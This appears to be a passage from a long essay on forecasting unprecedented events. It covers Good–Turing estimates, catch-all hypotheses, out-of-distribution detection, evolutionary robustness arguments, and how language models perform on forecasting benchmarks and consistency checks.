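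The *Good–Turing estimate* gets this figure from the data. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimated probability that the next observation will be of a new type is the share of past observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If 20 of 1,000 observations are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 2%. Statisticians, including Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet in their work on unseen species, call the probability being estimated the *missing mass*.

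This works because 20 of the 1,000 observations are the only ones of their type, so an observation picked at random has a 2% chance of being one of them. If all orders are equally likely, the last observation is equivalent to a random pick, so it had a 2% chance of being of a new type when it arrived. The chance for the next observation should be about the same. Since the estimate depends on only 20 observations, it could easily be off by half a percentage point or more.

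The estimate doesn't describe the new type or how much harm it might do. It also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the observations. If every financial crisis counts as its own type, every type has occurred once, and the estimated probability that the next crisis will be a new type is 1. If all crises count as one type, the estimate is 0. It is also 0 for the builder's 98 years without a dam failure, because "no failure" is the only type in the record and it occurred 98 times. Laplace's rule gives 1% for the same record because it counts failure as a possible outcome even though none has occurred.

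### Reserving probability for "something else"

New hypotheses pose a similar problem. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists include a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true, so that the listed ones don't take up all the probability. But as with the doctor's "something else", the catch-all doesn't determine how probable any piece of evidence is, so scientists can't use Bayes' rule to update its probability. Shimony advised against giving it a numerical probability.

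Some comparisons are still possible without that number. Suppose ten tosses of a coin alternate between heads and tails. This sequence is about 165 times as probable if the coin is fair as it is if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, so the evidence favours the fair-coin hypothesis by that ratio, whatever the catch-all predicts. But nobody can say how probable it is overall that the coin is fair.

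Suppose someone then thinks of a third hypothesis, that the coin always alternates and is equally likely to start on either side. The sequence has a probability of 1/2 under this hypothesis, 512 times its probability under the fair coin. The new hypothesis can get its prior probability from the catch-all, but someone has to choose the amount after seeing the data that suggested the hypothesis. The philosopher John Earman raised another difficulty. If each new theory gets half of what remains, a catch-all of 10% gives the first theory 5%, the second 2.5% and the fifth only 0.3%, although later theories aren't obviously less likely to be true.

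The statistician George Barnard put a more basic objection to Leonard Savage in a discussion published in 1962. In *The “catch-all” factor* (reprinted in 2015), Barnard points out that probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and denies that anyone can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain the data. Adding a catch-all hypothesis to cover everything unlisted formally completes the list, but the catch-all makes no predictions.

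### When the process itself changes

Laplace's rule and the Good–Turing estimate don't depend on the order of the observations. Suppose an event didn't happen in the first 90 years of a 98-year record but happened in each of the last eight. Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 9/100 for next year, the same as if the eight events had been scattered over the whole record. Someone who thinks conditions changed eight years ago would use only the last eight years and get 9/10. Laplace's rule can't be used to decide how much of the record to include, because it is based on the assumption that conditions didn't change.

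The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness. If biologists had sampled 1,000 molluscs from the Great Lakes in 1980 and found 20 species once each, they could have estimated a 2% chance that the next mollusc would belong to a species not yet in the sample. That estimate would have covered rare species already in the lakes. It would not have accounted for zebra mussels, which arrived from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, because the sample contained no information about shipping.

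A catch-all hypothesis allows for a change in the process, since such a change can be one of the unlisted possibilities. But it doesn't help predict what will happen afterward. A forecaster can do better by modelling how often such changes occur, for example by counting earlier invasions of other lakes, but this still assumes that the next change will be similar to previous ones.

### Networks that can answer "none of these"

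An ordinary classifier has no category for new types of input. *Open-set recognition* is the task of classifying familiar inputs while rejecting those that belong to none of the listed classes. A method that Bendale and Boult proposed in 2016 uses the network's scores to measure how far training examples usually lie from the average for their class. If a new input is unusually far away, the method moves some of the input's score from the listed classes to an extra class called "unknown". In *open-world recognition*, people also label the rejected inputs so that the system can learn the new classes.

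*Out-of-distribution detection* is broader, because an input can be unusual even if its class is familiar. A cartoon of a cat is unlike the photographs in a training set but still has a correct label, whereas a network trained only on cats and dogs has no correct label for an aeroplane. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple detector that flags an input if the network's highest class probability is below a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) treats this as the baseline and instead applies methods that statisticians developed for finding outliers. Other detectors, such as the Mahalanobis method, measure an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal features.

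*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach measures what its users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A low class probability shows that the network doesn't strongly favor any of the listed labels. A large distance shows that the input is unusual in the features the network happened to learn.

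In one experiment, a network learned to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis method gave a dog a higher score than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Detectors that use class probabilities to identify unfamiliar images made two kinds of error. Networks were uncertain about photographs that contained several objects, even though these came from the same collection as the training data, and they were confident about many unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and set the detectors' thresholds to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

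They also tested several common remedies:

- *Adding an "other" class.* They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- *Training for uncertainty on unusual images.* This improved detection on most tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes, which a good network should still recognize.
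- *Using larger networks.* These learned more of the relevant features, but even a very large one trained on images from across the internet left an error of more than 5% that Li and colleagues call irreducible.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the best possible performance was measured with a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

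They also argue, much as D'Angelo and Henning do, that measuring epistemic uncertainty can't solve the problem, because enough data can make a Bayesian network certain even about unfamiliar inputs. In their test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. But the argument holds only if the training data determine the whole function, as Young's hidden bit shows.

Modelling the familiar data directly, so that strange inputs get a low probability, seems more promising, but it can fall short even when the model is perfect. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Ranking values by how improbable they are under this model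 places an unfamiliar value above a familiar one 85% of the time. Treating larger values as stranger raises this to 92%.

The better ranking requires knowing where the unfamiliar values lie. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input came from a new source depends on how probable that input would be under both the new source and the old one. If 1% of inputs come from the new source and a certain input is 1,000 times as probable under the new source as under the old one, the probability that it came from the new source is 91%. If the input is equally probable under both, that probability stays at 1%. Li and colleagues want researchers to estimate this probability directly, but that requires the same missing information as updating a catch-all hypothesis. A detector can work well for the kinds of unfamiliar input its designers anticipated, but it has no comparable basis for detecting other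 kinds.

### The argument from evolution

Rejecting a strange input also doesn't determine what to do next. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, are more concerned with this problem. They call a system robust to Knightian uncertainty if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. Their argument has four premises:

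1. The world keeps producing such situations, partly because people, companies and other organisms keep adapting to one another.
2. The formalisms of reinforcement learning assume a closed world, in which such situations don't arise.
3. A network's ability to generalize from its training does not reliably make up for this.
4. Biological evolution has produced organisms that cope with unforeseen situations, without any list of possible situations or any explicit probabilities.

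They conclude that robustness to the unforeseen probably requires methods that work more like evolution.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent takes actions in an environment and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The usual theory assumes that people will use the agent in the same environment it was trained in. It also gives less weight to later rewards. If the weight falls by 1% per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one, so a distant disaster has almost no effect on what the agent learns. Training also usually consists of separate episodes, so a robot may learn to finish each task slightly faster by wearing out its motors, because the later damage doesn't reduce its reward in that episode.

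A defender can reply that the theory allows hidden facts about the environment, and one of those could be that the rules will change tomorrow. Lehman and colleagues answer that somebody has to specify the possible changes. An agent trained on many varied environments will learn to work out which kind it is in and apply a solution it has practised, but this training doesn't teach it to handle a kind of environment that the designer never thought of. The answer is convincing about current practice, though it doesn't show that the formalism itself excludes surprises.

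Generalization has limits because the best action in a new situation may differ from the best action in similar old ones. For example, an agent might learn to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, then find an unknown species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. Ordinary generalization would classify it as edible, but not eating it is wiser because it could be deadly.

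Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach to training "anticipate-and-train" and evolution's approach "diversify-and-filter". Organisms vary in how they live, new conditions eliminate many of them, and the survivors produce further variations. This filtering has no fixed time limit, so a lineage can flourish for 200 million years and then die out, as the trilobites did. It also never stops, because species create new conditions for each other. Lehman and colleagues aren't recommending standard evolutionary algorithms, which usually search for the best solution to one fixed problem.

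The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks, because we mostly see the survivors. Suppose 1,000 lineages face a new hazard that each has a 1% chance of surviving. About ten will survive, even if none is better prepared for the next hazard. Past survival is evidence of general robustness only if future hazards have something in common with past ones. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that a solution that has lasted a long time is likely to last longer, which is close to the assumption behind Laplace's rule. Filtering also requires failures, which are hard to accept when testing a car with passengers.

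The case for diversity is stronger. Suppose an unforeseen kind of weather has a 1% chance of making any given driving system fail. If 1,000 cars use independent systems, about ten will fail. If all 1,000 use the same system, the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every car fails. Diversity limits the damage even if nobody knows which weather is coming, but it doesn't give any of the systems a better probability for the event.

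### Can broad training be enough?

Lehman and colleagues concede much of the obvious objection that a network trained on enough of the world will rarely encounter anything completely new. They suggest that much of language use may amount to filling gaps between known examples, and large language models handle many tasks that their designers never listed. The training data also describes unforeseen events and how people deal with them, so the models may be able to apply that knowledge when prompted.

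One way to test the reply is with games whose rules, rewards and available actions can change abruptly at any point. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes such games. A rook, for example, might start moving like a bishop halfway through a chess game. In a milder version, an agent trained on chess would have to play variants with shuffled pieces. In a harder one, it would have to play poker or backgammon after only five to ten demonstrations. The designers choose the changes, so the uncertainty is Knightian only for the agent. Developers could also train agents for these games if they became a popular benchmark.

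As evidence against broad training, Lehman and colleagues cite language models that invent references, are vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and fail at long tasks because small errors compound. Failure at long tasks reveals little about how models handle novelty, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, even if every step is familiar. Jailbreaks are better evidence, because attackers look for prompts that the developers did not anticipate.

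Another of their examples is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. Its design reflects the theory that models struggle to learn skills that are rare in their training data. But Lehman and colleagues say that language models failed at ARC only "until recently", and they cite a 2024 report by ARC's creator, François Chollet, of a breakthrough score by OpenAI's o3 model. That result favours the reply, although o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so broad training may not fully explain the score.

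Lehman and colleagues accept that the failures of current models keep changing. So a list of failures from early 2025 can't show whether broad training is enough.

ARC tests how well a model adapts to a new rule after seeing examples of it. A forecaster has to assign a probability to an unprecedented outcome before there are any examples to learn from, so even a perfect ARC score would leave the forecaster's problem unsolved.

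## Testing language models on events without precedent

Forecasting contests come closer to this problem than ARC does, because a language model has to state its probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. By the summer of 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as strong human forecasters in some contests. But many contest questions are about things with a long record, such as elections and prices.

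### How well language models forecast now

The Forecasting Research Institute runs *ForecastBench*, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Software generates its "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, while its "market" questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) ranked superforecasters, with a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.081, ahead of every model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

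The superforecasters' median still ranked first overall on the leaderboard in Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*, with a score of 69.3. On this scale, as Epoch AI explains, an uninformed guess scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was close behind. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap that large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The tests did not detect a difference in accuracy, but they don't show that there is none. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

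The human scores come from a single round in 2024, and ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen" baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The baseline also depends heavily on a small number of market questions. According to *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much towards their overall score as their 521 dataset questions.

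The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with people who answer the same questions at the same time. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The bots' scores were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where 0 is a tie. The professionals won again in *FutureEval Spring Results*, although two bots slightly outscored one professional. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems would pass its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

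An AI system then won the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, on September 5, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports two AI systems in the top places. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported while the contest was still running that a bot was in the lead and five were in the top ten.

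The reports are therefore consistent about the win, which was the first by an AI in a seasonal Cup. The win doesn't contradict the professionals' lead, because the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. The Cup also covers only about four months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts over years.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much worse results on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi that closed in October and November 2025. About 40% of the answers were "yes", so a forecaster who said 40% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.24. Of the five models, only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 0.227. GPT-5.2 did worst, with 0.433. Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration.

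That conclusion probably rests on misinterpreted probabilities. The prompt called for a yes-or-no answer and then the probability of "yes". Nel's accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability below 50% on 177 questions, so its score is more credible. But its low probabilities were too low. It gave 36 events an average probability of 5.4%, so about two should have happened, but seven did.

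### Leaked answers and lucky bets

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so researchers often *backtest* a model instead. They limit it to information from before some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows several ways the answers can leak into such tests.

A test that uses only questions with known answers can leak those answers. If someone in 2035 uses such a test to ask a model whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" would not be certain until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found that early resolution revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and at least 10% in another. This is especially harmful for unprecedented events with distant deadlines, because questions about them can enter the test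 before the deadline only if the event has happened.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after an event can also reveal too much about it. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Such a question can't measure unawareness, because it includes the outcome that a forecaster would have had to imagine.

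Search engines leak later information too, even when researchers restrict the dates. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 returned prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the first question. KalshiBench had no such gap for two of the models it tested, whose stated cutoff was October 2025.

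Live contests avoid most of these leaks but have other problems. A model may copy human forecasts it finds online, which makes a comparison with humans circular. It may also do well by gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on one election that either side is equally likely to win. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who gives one side 100% gets either 0 or 1, which averages a worse 0.5, but has an even chance of coming first. Multiple entries make luck matter more. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who expects that, with enough AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

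### How much of this concerns new events

ForecastBench divides its results by the source of the questions and KalshiBench by topic, but neither separates events with a base rate from events without one. The closest substitute for that division is ForecastBench's market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute says often require judgement about "novel, one-off events". But a one-off event can still have many precedents. For example, one question in the Metaculus Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Forecasters could compare this new outbreak with earlier ones.

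Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of the systems' success to speed. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take a person a week, and it can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates and detailed analysis. If fast research is the systems' main advantage, their success in contests is weak evidence of how well they would forecast events without base rates.

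The usual methods have done badly at forecasting progress in AI, for example. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous open problems in mathematics) that year. Zvi's *AI #196* has since reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis.

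If the proof stands, it favours a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 5% by ten to one, but it doesn't show that 5% was wrong, since events with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty. A run of errors in the same direction would usually be much stronger evidence of bad forecasting. But, as some experts told Astral Codex Ten, AI capabilities are correlated, so the errors may amount to one large mistake about the speed of progress.

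### Why calibration cannot settle the matter

Suppose one model gives 1% to each of 100 independent questions about unprecedented events, and another gives 0.1% to each. These are the chances of each result if one or the other is right:

| True rate | No event in 100 questions | One event | Two or more | No event in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 37% | 26% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 37% |

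If none of the 100 events happens, the evidence favours a rate of 0.1% over a rate of 1% by only about 2.5 to 1. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 questions with no event, and ruling out 0.1% takes almost 3,000. The difference matters for decisions, because a 1% chance of losing $1 billion justifies spending up to $10 million to remove the risk, while a 0.1% chance justifies at most $1 million.

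The Brier score barely changes with such errors. If the true rate is 1%, a model that says 0.1% raises its average score by only 0.00008. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 2024 ForecastBench scores of 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.096 for superforecasters, a gap about 300 times as large. A model could be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event with little effect on its leaderboard position. Log loss penalizes the error more, by 0.014 per question, but it still takes many questions to distinguish that penalty from luck.

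The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If all 100 depend on whether one new technology works, they provide little more evidence than a single question would.

Even with thousands of independent questions, calibration would still describe a group of forecasts and not any one of them, as in the X-ray example. If half the questions have a true probability of 0.1% and half 3.9%, a model that gives 2% to every question is calibrated, although every forecast is wrong.

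This matters less for daily weather forecasts, because tomorrow will probably resemble some of the days in the record. Planetary-scale geoengineering, contact with alien life and a new type of financial collapse have little in common except that none has happened. A forecaster's good record on the first two would be weak evidence of skill at predicting the third. It might show good judgement in general, and Knight thought firms choose managers on that kind of evidence.

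### Attempts at a direct test

*Free Energy Heuristics* offers 79 Knightian items as a benchmark, with 50 control items for comparison. The Knightian items include one-off forecasts, invented scenarios, open-ended dilemmas and strategic situations. The experiment used a subset of 45 items. Seven models answered each one five times at each of five reasoning lengths, which produced 7,875 responses.

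Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the Knightian items by about 17 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of 8 to 26, but did not lower it on controls with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and large models and weaker in the two frontier systems. It was absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

This experiment tested how long a model should reason and did not check probabilities against outcomes. On items without a settled answer, "accuracy" can only mean agreement with a standard the designer chose. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with the same clinical profile, and no later event will show which procedure for choosing between them was right. The paper also develops a score for how unreliable a model's own evidence is, based partly on how much its answers vary between prompts and repeated runs. So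 far, only simulations support that score, and the main experiment sorted the items by category instead. The pool of items could still be useful for testing whether models can identify questions that have no well-founded answer.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models to estimate risks that cannot be checked against outcomes, such as the chance that an attacker with certain abilities breaches a certain target. One successful attack would be consistent with many different underlying rates. Their method imitates the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's views, and then revise their estimates. Copies of a language model play the different experts.

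Estimates of the real risks can't be checked, so the panels were tested on similar quantities with known values. A panel estimated one AI agent's hidden success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on the three benchmarks, while predicting the average of the remaining results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Without the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, the models lost most of this advantage.

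This is good evidence that the panels use relevant information, but that information comes from precedents, namely similar agents. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent in the data, which is the closest these tests come to an unprecedented event. The panelists' ranges of plausible values contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals.

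The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier risk studies. The panels and experts differed most on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. The agreement only modestly supports the panels' estimates, since people and models may rely on the same publications.

Games can provide the repeated outcomes that history doesn't. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game based on *Civilization*, to study forecasts about cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, replay it many times, and compare the probability a model gave an event with how often the event follows from that position. Each replay gives another independent label for the same input. But the program limits what can happen in the game, so a good score would be weak evidence that the model can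 forecast outcomes nobody has listed.

Astral Codex Ten also describes an ideal test for long-term forecasts, in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then have it forecast them. The test could include events that had no precedent at the time. Because researchers would choose the questions with hindsight, they would have to avoid revealing which surprises were coming.

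### Consistency checks

Researchers can detect some errors in a model's forecasts before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives 30% to planetary-scale spraying before 2040 and, when asked separately, 50% to no such spraying. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is off by at least 10 percentage points. A model that gives 7% to spraying before 2035 and 5% to spraying before 2040 is also inconsistent, because any spraying before 2035 is also before 2040.

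Lee and colleagues describe a data set for testing whether forecasts follow ten consistency rules, including negation, paraphrase and consequence. They also report that the winner of one Metaculus contest for AI systems improved its forecasts by considering related outcomes together. For example, if the question was whether the first fall in GDP would come in autumn, the system also considered summer and winter. This suggests that work on consistency can improve accuracy, at least on questions that resolve.

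Consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong. A model passes the negation test whether it gives spraying 1% and no spraying 99%, or 40% and 60%. The test also assumes that each answer is a single best estimate. A cautious forecaster who uses intervals might give 30% and 50% as the lowest defensible probabilities for the two outcomes, which is coherent even though they fail the test by not adding up to 100%.

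Consistency checks are more useful when they connect a new question to questions with a track record. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system built by FutureSearch gives a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040, on the grounds that several things, including the biology, clinical trials and public adoption, would all have to go well. If a model gives each of three necessary steps a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, it should give the whole project at most a 6.4% chance.

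Forecasters can compare some of these steps with past cases, such as earlier vaccine efforts, but the calculation depends on listing the right steps. Leaving out an obstacle makes the result too high, and overlooking a route to success that skips a step may make it too low. Consistency checks can't detect a possibility that is missing from all the questions.

### Whether to state a number

One reason to state a number is that it makes disagreement easier to examine. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that policy debates about complex risks are harder to follow without probabilities for reference. Someone who puts the chance of halving respiratory infections at 30% can go through FutureSearch's reasons and find the step that explains why their estimate differs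 from FutureSearch's. *Telling the Future* points out that every decision involves an implicit forecast. A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and nobody can check an unstated estimate for consistency.

The case against giving a probability for an unprecedented event is that readers can't tell how little may support it. A figure of 7% may come from a thousand similar cases or from a list of steps that someone has just thought of. A good contest record makes this worse, because it leads readers to trust the system's figures for unprecedented events more than the record justifies. Contests score only how close a model's probabilities come to the outcomes, not whether those probabilities have a sound basis. On this view, a model that always gives a number encourages people to act as though someone had calculated the risk, which is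 the habit Keynes described.

The objection is stronger against giving a single, unexplained number than against using numbers at all. For the geoengineering question, Laplace's rule gave probabilities from 0.3% to 38%, depending on when the record starts. A model that outputs this range, with the explanation that it comes from the choice of starting date, is more informative than one that outputs only 11% or a refusal. Decision-makers must still choose a figure within the range or a rule such as maxmin, and no forecasting record shows which choice is right.
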